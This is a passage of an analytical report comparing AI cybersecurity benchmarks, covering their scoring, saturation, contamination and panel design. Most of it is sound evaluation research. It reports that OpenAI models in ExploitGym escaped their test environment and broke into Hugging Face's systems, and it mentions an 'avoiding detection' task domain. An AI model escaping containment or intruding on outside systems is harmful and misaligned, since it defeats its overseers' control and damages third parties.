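| Claude Opus 5 | 65.6% (14 August) | 51.0% (25 August) |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.8% (14 August) | 20.0% (25 August) |

GLM 5.2's first score, an F1 of 39%, made news because it beat Claude Code. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) warns that this was a single run. Even with every report correct, that F1 requires a recall of at least 24%, so the model must have found at least 1.5 times as many flaws as it did in August. The prompt was apparently the same both times, and Semgrep's August posts don't explain the drop. Some of it is probably due to chance, since GLM 5.2 often reports different flaws when it scans the same code again.

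Claude Opus 5's recall fell from 58.8% to 38.2% between two August posts published eleven days apart, while its precision barely changed. The earlier figures are in Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026). Nine other results are identical in both posts, so a new matching rule for the whole table can't explain the drop. New runs are more likely, since Semgrep had already announced that it would rerun GLM 5.3, whose score also changed. With the earlier figure for Opus 5, the gap between the best and worst models would be 8.8-fold, and the claim that the harness matters more than the model would no longer hold.

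The list of real flaws may have changed too. Claude Opus 4.7's run cost $18.60, or $0.66 per real flaw found, so it found about 28. That is 23.5% of 119, which matches the recall in the table, but 19.4% of 144. The figures for GLM 5.2 and Opus 4.8 also fit a total of 119.

Mythos found 20 flaws, which is 13.9% of 144, so Semgrep seems to have scored it against a longer list. If all 20 were on the shorter list, Mythos's recall would be 16.8%. That is slightly higher than GLM 5.2's recall, although Semgrep says GLM 5.2 beat Mythos on both precision and recall.

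Differences of a few points on this benchmark therefore mean very little. The broader finding that it is far from solved is better supported, because no published run without a special harness has found more than 59% of the flaws. A better harness reached 72.2% recall, so the models' low scores aren't due to a low limit on the achievable score.

### The audit of July 2026

A model could score well by recognizing familiar-looking code without understanding why it is unsafe. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) describes an audit that looked for this in the hardest of the four codebases, which contains 27 real IDORs. Semgrep ran five models and its own tool five times each and applied four tests:

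- Counterfactual: Semgrep adds the missing check, with as small a change as possible, and scans the code again. The model should stop reporting the flaw.
- Renaming: meaningless names replace the real ones, so `get_file_by_id` becomes `mv8`. The flaw is still there, so the model should still report it.
- Look-alikes: the model should not report safe code with the same shape, such as a function that deletes any record but that only administrators can call.
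- Stability: the model should report the same flaws each time it scans the same code.

All six systems scored a perfect 1 on the counterfactual test and at least 0.97 on the look-alikes. The other results varied more:

| System | Renaming | Stability | Flaws found in any scan | Average recall per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 4 of 27 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 4 of 27 | 15% |
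| MiniMax M3 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 5 of 27 | 16% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 6 of 27 | 14% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 7 of 27 | 16% |
| Semgrep Multimodal | 0.78 | 0.93 | 6 of 27 | 21% |

Semgrep concludes that none of the models is gaming the benchmark. The counterfactual result is good evidence that the models detect whether the check is present, but only for the few flaws they reported. A model that reports very little can easily pass the look-alike test, and one that reported nothing would get a perfect score. The renaming scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.7's confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 1.07, although the score can't exceed 1.

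More importantly, all five models missed the same 19 of the 27 flaws. All five found 4 of the others, and only some found the remaining 4. Together, the models found 8 flaws, only one more than Kimi K2.7 found alone. Semgrep's own tool found 2 of the 19 that the models missed.

Semgrep then read the code around the missed flaws. To find about half of these flaws, a model had to follow the authorization logic through several functions. Others had the same simple structure as flaws the models had found. The models reported missing checks in functions that handle files, but overlooked the same mistake in functions that handle documents, prompts and tools. File downloads are a standard example in tutorials on IDORs, so Semgrep suspects the models learned the textbook case rather than the general rule.

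This is somewhat at odds with the claim that the models don't rely on surface patterns. Both could be true if the models reason properly about the code they examine but familiarity influences which code they examine closely. The audit didn't test this directly.

The audit also shows that an unsolved benchmark can be poor at ranking models, since the five models' results differed on only 4 of the 27 flaws.

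Semgrep chose this codebase for its difficulty and says recall is meaningfully higher on the others. The models ran in different harnesses, and several have since been replaced by newer versions. A preview of the same audit for server-side request forgery, another family of web flaws, suggests the problem isn't limited to IDORs. GLM 5.2 again flagged none of the look-alikes, but the share of flaws it found in at least one scan fell from 22% to 5.6%.

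### ExploitBench and its ladder of capabilities

ExploitBench is narrow in a different way, since all of its 41 flaws are in Chrome's V8 engine. The agent receives the official patch, so the hard part is turning the flaw into an attack rather than finding it.

V8 keeps the objects that a web page creates in a walled-off area of memory, called the sandbox, so that a flaw in the engine doesn't immediately give an attacker control of the whole process. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divide the attack into 16 capabilities in five tiers. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws four of the nine models reached each stage, counting the best of three runs of up to 300 turns:

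| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| Control memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Reach memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirect the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run code of the agent's choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ladder shows that most models stopped at the sandbox. A test that checked only for code execution would have given eight of the nine models a score of zero, and one that checked only for a crash would have made GPT-5.5 look fairly close to Mythos Preview.

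The grader checks each stage automatically. For example, to show that it can read memory outside the sandbox, the agent must supply a function that returns a random number the grader has hidden there. The grader runs this test in three rounds with different memory layouts, so copying addresses from a published exploit doesn't work, although a model can still reuse the exploit's method. Agents submitted 429 inputs with fixed addresses copied into them, and none earned credit for the capability they were meant to demonstrate.

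The weaker models did best on type confusions (where a program treats one kind of data as another) in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. They made much less progress on mistakes in V8's compiler, which require reasoning about several stages of optimization. Mythos Preview succeeded on both, so the difference between the two kinds of flaw largely disappeared once a model was strong enough.

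Extra prompting had mixed effects. When the harness reminded the agent to submit its work or keep going, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 flaws with or without such reminders. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's designers verified the results.

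### ExploitBench's rapid saturation

ExploitBench looked far from solved in May 2026. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of the 16 capabilities, or 60%, without reminders. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 70% for Claude Opus 5, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

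According to Epoch AI, the percentage on the public leaderboard is the average share of capabilities across runs. If OpenAI used the same measure, GPT-6 Astra ran its own code on all 41 flaws in every run. The functional ceiling would then be 100%, and the benchmark would have lasted less than four months as a test of the strongest models. OpenAI ran the test on its own model, without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users.

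OpenAI also doubted that skill alone explained the perfect score. All 41 flaws were public, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites contamination as the reason for building a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On this test, GPT-6 Astra ran its own code in 39.0% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.5%. The 300-turn limit held Sol back, and it reached 11.5% with looser limits.

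Memorization alone does not explain the drop from 100% to 39%. The new test also requires exploits to work against official Chrome releases, and OpenAI says that some of the flaws may not allow code execution. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which memorization can't easily explain.

The new score is quite uncertain because it is based on only 20 flaws. If each flaw counts as one independent trial, the standard error on Astra's 39% is about 11 points, and its lead over Sol, which scored 11.5%, is roughly twice the standard error of the difference. Scores on the new test can still rise a lot, but the test can detect only large differences between models.

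In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), Brumley warns that the findings on V8 may not carry over to web applications. He is chief AI and science officer at Bugcrowd, which builds environments for training frontier models in security skills. Lee and Brumley point out that ExploitBench's exact, automatic grading suits such training well. Because of this, similar tests may saturate sooner.

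### Finding and exploiting flaws in smart contracts

EVMbench tests finding flaws separately from exploiting them. OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released it in February 2026, with 120 flaws from 40 professional audits of smart contracts. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6%, while GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%.

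Those scores come from different models, so they are weak evidence that detection is harder. The effect of hints is stronger evidence. When agents received hints about where a flaw was, their exploitation rate rose from 63% to 96%, and their repair rate from 39% to 94%. The hints eliminated about nine in ten failures on both tasks. The agents could exploit and repair nearly all of these flaws once they knew where to look.

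These are launch scores, and later models have probably improved on them. Results on SCONE-Bench, another smart-contract benchmark, suggest how quickly exploitation scores can saturate. Mythos Preview got a perfect score there, but on an updated version with only 12 contracts instead of the original 405, and with eight tries at each. Attackers exploited all 12 after the models' training data ended, so Mythos Preview can't have memorized the attacks.

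Twelve successes leave considerable uncertainty, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would solve all 12 about one time in twenty. An agent on SCONE-Bench can also assume that the contract is vulnerable, and it can stop after one working attack. An auditor doesn't know in advance whether a contract has a flaw, and has to keep looking after finding the first one.

### What keeps a narrow test difficult

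All the tests below are narrow in their flaws or their targets, but their best scores differ greatly:

| Benchmark | Information given | Required result | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's overflow tests | A 100-line program | One input that changes a number | 100% |
| CyberGym Level 1, single models | Code and a description of one flaw | One crashing input | 85.6% |
| ExploitBench | Code and the patch for one flaw | Code execution | 100% |
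| EVMbench, detection | The audited code | The flaws in it | 45.6% |
| Semgrep's IDOR benchmark | Code and a description of the family | All the flaws in four codebases | 58.8% recall (model alone), 72.2% (special harness) |

Scores are highest when the agent knows that there is a flaw and roughly where it is. It can then keep trying until a crash or captured secret shows that it has succeeded. An agent looking for every IDOR in a codebase gets no similar signal that it has found them all, so it has to decide when to stop. The models in Semgrep's audit stopped far too early.

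Flaws are also harder to find when they break rules specific to an application, because the agent has to work out what the application is supposed to allow before it can recognize a violation. The best agent on AnonVul, a benchmark of business-logic flaws in disguised software, found only 23% of the flaws. On DREA, no model scored more than 20% on missing access checks, although one exceeded 70% on code injection.

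A penalty for false reports prevents an agent from scoring well by reporting everything, but only if the test contains enough safe code. In Semgrep's benchmark, 144 of the 275 labelled places are real flaws. An agent that flagged all 275 would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 52%. Its F1 would be 69%, higher than any score Semgrep has published for a model without a special harness. An agent that reported everything would score much lower if the grader also counted false alarms elsewhere in the code, where most endpoints are presumably safe.

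Some newer tests use safe code that is easier to mistake for vulnerable code. AWS's Deception Benchmark, introduced in September 2026, contains 14,822 code samples in 16 languages. Its safe samples look vulnerable but include a protection that blocks the attack. Precision hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones in Semgrep's August table, but samples like these should make it informative again.

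Grading by depth mainly makes a test useful for a wider range of models. It did little to delay saturation on ExploitBench, because GPT-6 Astra could reach the highest level. It may delay saturation more when the agent also has to search for vulnerabilities. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports results from 100 private web applications. Agents receive no source code or hints and have to complete all four stages of an attack. In November 2026, the best model solved 22 and the next two solved 21 each. The site's operators market similar exercises for training AI, so they have some interest in showing that current models fall short.

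Some tests of finding flaws in source code still had room for improvement in June 2026, when Epoch AI suspected that CyberGym was saturated. Semgrep had just published a recall of 12.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 on its own benchmark, and EVMbench's best detection score at its launch in February had been below 50%. But Semgrep has a product to sell, so its benchmark can't fully replace an independent public test.

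The IDOR benchmark may soon be solved. Its main obstacle is the search, and ordinary software can already list the endpoints for a model to examine. Other developers can build harnesses that do the same, and a recall of 72.2% in August suggests this approach works well.

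## What does a panel of specialised tests show that one test cannot?

A panel of specialised tests shows which kinds of flaw, which targets and which stages of work an agent can handle. ExploitBench and Semgrep's IDOR benchmark each cover one small part of that range. With results from several such tests side by side, readers can see an agent's weakness in one area even when it is strong in another.

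### Choosing what to test

A panel's designers must choose vulnerability families (such as memory errors or missing access checks), targets (such as browsers or phones) and stages of work. The stages of an attack are finding, reproducing and exploiting a flaw, to which Yan adds achieving the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. A panel for defenders would add patching. No panel covers every combination of family, target and stage. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* describes 257 challenges in five domains: unknown flaws, known flaws, APIs, websites and cloud systems. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also has five categories, and includes industrial robots and contests in which agents attack and defend at once.

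The harness and the budget also need to be held constant, because both can change a score a lot. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that run from finding a flaw to patching it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of them in the Claude Code harness and 5.4% in OpenHands. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19.2% with a limit of $10 per task and 34.1% with no cost limit.

Designers also have to decide how to spread their tasks. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks from the same family, 100 tasks from one family say as much about general security skill as 3.3 independent tasks. The same 100 tasks say more if they come from several families, but each family's own score becomes less precise:

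| Families | Tasks per family | Effective number of tasks for the average | Standard error of one family's score, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.3 | 5 points |
| 4 | 25 | 12 | 10 points |
| 10 | 10 | 27 | 16 points |
| 20 | 5 | 45 | 22 points |

The third column assumes that skill in one family does not predict skill in another, which is too optimistic, but the trade-off still exists. A panel with ten tasks per family gives a decent overall average but very rough family scores. Wiz's domains average about 51 challenges each, so two models need to differ by about 20 points in a domain before the gap is clear.

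### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a panel covers three families and two agents get these scores:

| | Memory errors | Injection flaws | Missing access checks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 90 | 0 | 60 |
| Agent B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Agent A is the better choice for the maintainers of a video library written in C. An online shop that must stop customers from opening each other's orders would do better with B, because A misses every flaw of that kind. A company that can afford both could use A for the first two families and B for the third, for an average score of 80.

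The difference is even larger if the columns are successive stages of one job, such as finding, reproducing and patching a flaw. Agent A never finishes a job, while Agent B finishes about 22% of them if the stages are independent, since 0.6³ ≈ 0.22.

A summary score depends on how the test families are weighted. If access checks have weight w and the other two families share the rest equally, A scores 90(1 − w) and B scores 60, so A scores higher only if w is below one third. Equal weights produce a tie, but they are no more neutral than weights based on how common each flaw is or how much damage it does.

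Weighting results by damage can let a few tasks dominate the overall score. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulated money on the updated SCONE-Bench, $15 million more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12 contracts. If a panel publishes each model's result on each test, readers can apply their own weights.

### Five designs compared

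Five designs from 2026 show how much panels differ. ExploitGym and CyberGym-E2E come from overlapping academic groups. The other three come from companies or sites with something to sell. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes attacks on real phones, databases and services. depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) describes a test of code auditing, and BB Arena tests attacks on web applications and APIs.

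| Panel | Flaws and targets | Work | Hidden answers | Cost of a false report | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in user programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Exploiting | Flaws public, most full exploits not | None | 17.5% at launch, 48.5% by November |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 memory errors in 139 C and C++ projects | Finding, reproducing, patching | Flaws public | None | 65.9% |
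| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on real systems | Finding and exploiting | No planted flaw | None | 38% |
| dfbench | 910 flaws of 27 types in 253 code examples | Finding, and rescanning changed code | Tasks private | Lower precision, on 27 examples | Recall chart ends at 70% |
| BB Arena | 100 web and API labs | Finding and exploiting | Labs private | None | 22% |

The top scores are not comparable, because the agents get different help and have different tasks. In ExploitGym, the agent starts with an input that crashes the program, while in BB Arena it has only the running application.

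The tests in a panel also vary in realism. *ExploitGym* reports that Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws when standard protections, such as randomised memory addresses, were turned off. When the researchers reran those tasks with the protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45. GPT-5.5 dropped from 120 to 21.

CyberGym-E2E checks each task in four steps. An agent completes the task if its input crashes the program, its patch stops that crash, and the project's own tests still pass. The fourth step, used only for diagnosis, checks whether the patch also stops the crash from the original proof of concept (PoC). Often it doesn't, because the agent found and fixed a different flaw. A separate "patch-only" test supplies the original PoC, which isolates the skill of repairing code.

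### Counting false reports

dfbench is the only one of the five that penalizes false reports. An unexpected report may describe a real flaw that nobody has labelled, so depthfirst looks only at reports in a file where someone has already found and fixed a flaw. The project must be popular, and nine months must have passed without anyone reporting another flaw there. depthfirst then assumes any further report in that file is false unless a human reviewer finds otherwise.

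To justify this, depthfirst estimates the chance that a quiet file still hides a flaw. Let π be the chance that the file had a second flaw at the start, and S the share of such files with no second report so far. Then

chance of a hidden flaw = 1 − (1 − π)/S

If π is 10% and S is 92%, the chance is 1 − 0.90/0.92 ≈ 2%. depthfirst uses this value of π and points out that the downward trend over time doesn't depend on it. But π does affect the size of the risk, which would be 24% if π were 30% and S stayed the same.

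The human reviews are therefore the better evidence. They changed the measured precision by less than 5%, and reviewers found no more real flaws in later rounds. But the check does not count false reports in any other files, so a model's true precision across a whole project could be quite different.

### Scoring attacks that nobody has planned

FrontierCyber has no planted flaws, and for most challenges nobody knows a solution in advance. Each challenge has a real system, a security objective and a fixed starting position. In one, the agent can only send a text message to a phone and must gain access that survives a restart. In another, it must write a spreadsheet file that makes a program read memory it shouldn't.

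Irregular estimates the difficulty of each challenge before any model attempts it. The estimate depends on the programming language, how much code the agent can see, how thoroughly people have searched the system for flaws, how often they have found them, the starting privileges, the number of steps a working attack would probably need, and the strength of the defences. For a phone, Irregular starts with the score for similar software, such as a browser if the attack begins with a link, and multiplies it by factors for the point of entry, the objective and the device's settings. Irregular then assigns each challenge to one of four difficulty bands.

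Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two models on the same version of the test:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

The increase from 34 to 86 is far too large to be luck. The difficulty bands are less convincing, because GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular warns that the estimate for a single challenge can be wrong, but averages over whole bands should be more reliable. The bands need recalibration before the claim that a model "solves Hard challenges" can mean much.

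The Elite result is also weak evidence. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, GPT-5.6 Sol's 34 solves imply at least about 195 challenges in the lower three bands, which leaves at most about 30 for Elite. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 30 about 4% of the time, and would be more likely to fail them all if there were fewer. Some Elite challenges may also have no solution. ExploitGym's functional ceiling is uncertain, and FrontierCyber's is unknown.

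Irregular uses hidden markers to help credit partial progress. For example, a web page open in a phone's browser shouldn't be able to learn which apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if this name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions. Experts then judge how far the attack went, with help from a scoring model that they calibrate on examples they have graded. The model gets credit for a full solution only if it produces a hidden flag or similar proof.

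Each result belongs to a dated snapshot, which records the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules. The date of a run matters even if the snapshot stays the same. Suppose one model attempts a database challenge in June, someone publishes the flaw in July, and another model attempts the challenge in September. The second model may have had access to the details, so its success wouldn't show that it can discover unknown flaws. Irregular therefore compares only models that ran on the same snapshot at the same time. This reduces the problem but can't remove it, because models tested on the same day can have different knowledge cutoffs.

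### Where the ranking changes

The best reason to use a panel would be that models change places between its cells. Some changes of this kind are bound to happen by chance. If two equally good models compete in ten cells and each cell is a coin toss, the probability that each wins at least one is

1 − 2 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.998

A change of leader is therefore evidence of different skills only if the gaps are large compared with their errors. ExploitGym provides the best example. The table shows how many flaws the two leading models exploited in each domain:

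| | User programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |

Mythos Preview leads overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited almost twice as many kernel flaws. GPT-5.5's kernel lead is 5.2 percentage points, or 1.8 standard errors, so luck could explain it. But Mythos Preview leads by 6.9 points on user programs, so the gap between the models shifts by about 12 points from one domain to the other. That shift is more than three standard errors if the tasks are independent, so the models' relative strength seems to depend on the target.

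Part of the difference may come from the harness, because each model ran in its developer's own and Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. Each model had only one attempt per task.

The two models also solved different tasks within the domains. They had 91 in common, so together they exploited 186, which is 29 more than Mythos Preview alone, though a second attempt by Mythos Preview would also have added some. Mythos Preview's overall lead also depends on the grading rule. It shrinks from 157 to 120 down to 226 to 210 if an exploit through any flaw counts.

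CyberGym-E2E shows a change between stages of work. These are the results on its first 615 tasks, with at most $10 and 90 minutes per task:

| | Patch only | Finds a crash | Completes the task | Also fixes the original flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |

All three models lead in at least one column, but several of the leads are tiny. The clearest reversal is between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Opus leads by 24 points when the models receive the PoC, but trails by 5 points, about two standard errors, when they have to find a crash themselves.

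Price explains at least part of that reversal. More than half of Opus's runs stopped because they reached the $10 limit, and without a cost limit Opus completed more tasks than either rival did with the limit. The limited result is useful to someone with $10 to spend per task, but it doesn't show that Opus is worse at finding flaws.

The reversal disappeared with newer models. Under the same limits on the full 920 tasks, GPT-5.4 led in every column. It completed 65.9% of tasks, compared with 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-Bench. All three test exploitation, though, so they provide little evidence about whether one model would also lead at audits or repairs.

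dfbench shows a conflict between two measures of the same work. Models that find more of the real flaws tend to have lower precision, because they report more of everything. depthfirst gives the example of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which tends to stop after one or two suspicions and so makes fewer false reports. GPT-5.6 Sol keeps looking and finds more, but many of its reports describe attacks that would need unlikely conditions. More reasoning can even hurt when a model rescans code after a fix, because it talks itself into believing that the old flaw is still there.

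On BB Arena, Claude Opus 5 solved the most labs (22), while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved the most on the first attempt (17). DeepSeek solved 21 in total, at $1.59 per solved lab compared with $41.97 for Opus 5. The two are effectively tied on success alone. Even Opus 5's lead over the fifth-placed model, which solved 12, is just under two standard errors.

GPT-6 Sol was near the top of Vals AI's CyberBench in November 2026, with about 78%, but solved only 5 of BB Arena's 100 labs, fewer than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It spent an average of 6 minutes on each lab, compared with 24 for Opus 5, so it may have given up too early rather than lacked the skill. Even so, the result is useful to anyone who plans to use the model in a similar harness.

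Panels add information, although the evidence for this is weaker than the many changes of leader between tests suggest. They seem to help most when the leading models are close overall, since a model that is far ahead tends to lead on nearly every test.

### Cost, secrecy and commercial interests

Panels take a lot of work and time to build. Zhang and colleagues call adding new tasks to BountyBench "highly labor-intensive". Shi and colleagues automated most of this work for CyberGym-E2E, but their filters kept only 615 of about 1,400 candidate tasks, and an expert still had to check the tests for each one. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* reports that FrontierCyber took six months to build.

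Running a panel can also be expensive. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on ExploitGym, so one pass through all 898 tasks costs about $31,000. Running each task five times to reduce the effect of chance would cost about $155,000.

Tests of exploitation also need secure isolation. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models attempted ExploitGym in July 2026 without their usual safeguards and with limited internet access. They used a previously unknown flaw in a software download service to escape the test environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

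Many panels keep their tasks private. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a test of multi-step attacks, does this to avoid contamination. But outsiders then can't check for faulty tasks, and such checks have revealed serious problems in public benchmarks, including CyberGym and SWE-bench Verified. Publishing tasks once they leave the panel would be a reasonable compromise, because outsiders could check past scores without contaminating the current test.

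Commercial interests make outside checks more important. depthfirst's own system, dfs-large1, appears in the dfbench chart beside competing models. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, and Wiz sells security products.

ExploitGym has authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though the academic authors designed the benchmark. The judging could favour Anthropic. Two judges decided whether most models' exploits used the intended flaw, but Claude alone judged the runs of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When humans checked a sample, they found that Claude had wrongly accepted 2 of 28 unrelated exploits and the other judge had accepted none. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's successes would be false, which would hardly affect its lead of 37.

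Refusals can leave gaps in a panel. BB Arena tested 31 combinations of model and effort setting, but doesn't rank 11 of them because safety refusals stopped them in more than 10 labs. A ranking of the other 20 can't show which model is the most capable overall, but it is useful to customers who would encounter the same refusals.

### Saturation one cell at a time

Panels don't escape saturation, but their cells can reach it at different times. Irregular's Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 short tasks in three domains, shows this clearly:

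| Average success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Two of the three domains are saturated and scores on the third have hardly improved, but GPT-6 Astra's average of 84% could be read as a little room to improve in all three. These figures are rough because there are only 22 tasks, or about seven per domain on average.

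CyberGym-E2E is saturating unevenly too. GPT-5.4 completed 97% of the tasks in which it had found a crash, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2-Codex. By this measure, patching a flaw that the agent has found itself is close to saturated, and most remaining failures come from the search for flaws. The tests are an imperfect check, because Shi and colleagues saw a few shallow patches pass all of them.

ExploitGym leaves less room for improvement than GPT-6 Cyber's score suggests. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure. If Epoch AI's estimated ceiling of 65% is right and OpenAI used the standard scoring, the model has solved about three quarters of the solvable tasks. Six months earlier, the best model had solved about a quarter.

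Avoiding planted flaws doesn't prevent saturation either, as AISI's Zero Energy range has already shown.

### Replacing tasks without losing the comparison

A panel can replace a saturated test and keep the rest, but scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. CyberGym-E2E grew from 615 tasks to 920, and no model has published results on both versions. The best completion rate rose from 22.6% to 65.9%, but some of that increase could come from the new tasks being easier. The best patch-only score rose only from 82.3% to 87.1%, which is weak evidence that the new flaws aren't much easier to repair, though they could still be easier to find.

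Running an older model on both versions solves part of the problem. Suppose model X scores 70% on the old version and 50% on the new one, and model Y scores 65% on the new one. Y would look worse than X if its score were compared with X's old 70%, but it is 15 points better on the new version. Irregular compared models this way when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same snapshot.

However, older models eventually become unavailable. Shi and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3 Pro out of a later analysis because Google had retired it. Designers can also keep some tasks in every version and use item response theory to put all the results on one scale. The shared tasks must stay secret, or newer models may learn the answers, which would make progress look faster than it is.

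The choice of which tasks to remove can also distort the ranking. Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 tasks, including 70 that both solve. If the designers remove the 80 tasks that the first model solved, it scores 0 on the remaining 20 and the second scores 10, so the first looks much worse even though they tied on the full test. If the designers remove only the 70 tasks that both models solved, each solves 10 of the remaining 30 and they remain tied.

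## How well do general leaderboards predict security capability?

General leaderboards include very few security tasks, so they can predict a model's hacking skill only if that skill rises with skill at mathematics, coding or office work. These skills probably do rise together across models released years apart. There is little evidence about whether they do among the leading models at any one time, and some of it suggests they don't.

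### How two leaderboards form one score

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It adapts item response theory, with whole benchmarks in the place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, given by its ECI. D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which work like the difficulty and discrimination of a single task. Two general benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should therefore improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

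The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the method to forecast progress and look for sudden accelerations.

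Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, uses a plain weighted average for its Intelligence Index. These are the weights in version 5.0.1, from November 2026, as given in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*:

| Category | What the model does | Tests and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Office projects, business software, long documents | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
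| Coding | Changes to open-source code, work in a terminal | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Research workflows, physics problems | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | Factual recall, expert-level exam questions | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

A ten-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 therefore adds one point to the index, regardless of which kind of task produced the gain. The company chose these weights, whereas in the ECI the fit determines each test's influence.

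### How much security they contain

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks for the ECI as of September 2026. Judging by their names, only Cybench and ExploitBench are dedicated security tests, though Terminal-Bench 2.0 includes some security tasks. Cybench and ExploitBench each have a perfect score from at least one leading model, so neither now helps much to distinguish the strongest models.

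The Artificial Analysis index has no dedicated security test. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists security as one of seven fields covered by the 66 tasks in that test, which is part of the index. If the tasks were spread evenly, about nine would concern security, and a model that solved all nine would score 1.4 points higher on the 100-point index than one that solved none.

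This small share may shrink further. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight tasks from version 3.0, two of them because models refused to do them. The announcement doesn't list the fields of those two tasks, but hacking is a common reason for refusal. Refusals are also one of the two main causes of the remaining errors. Dropping tasks that models refuse makes a general test fairer to models with strict safeguards, but less informative about what those models could do without the safeguards.

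Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular kinds of work. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes six, none of which is for security: finance, strategy and operations, law, healthcare, engineering and economics.

### The case for using a general score

The argument for general scores is that models good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they have in common, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. (Epoch's write-up swaps these two numbers in one place, and gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17.)

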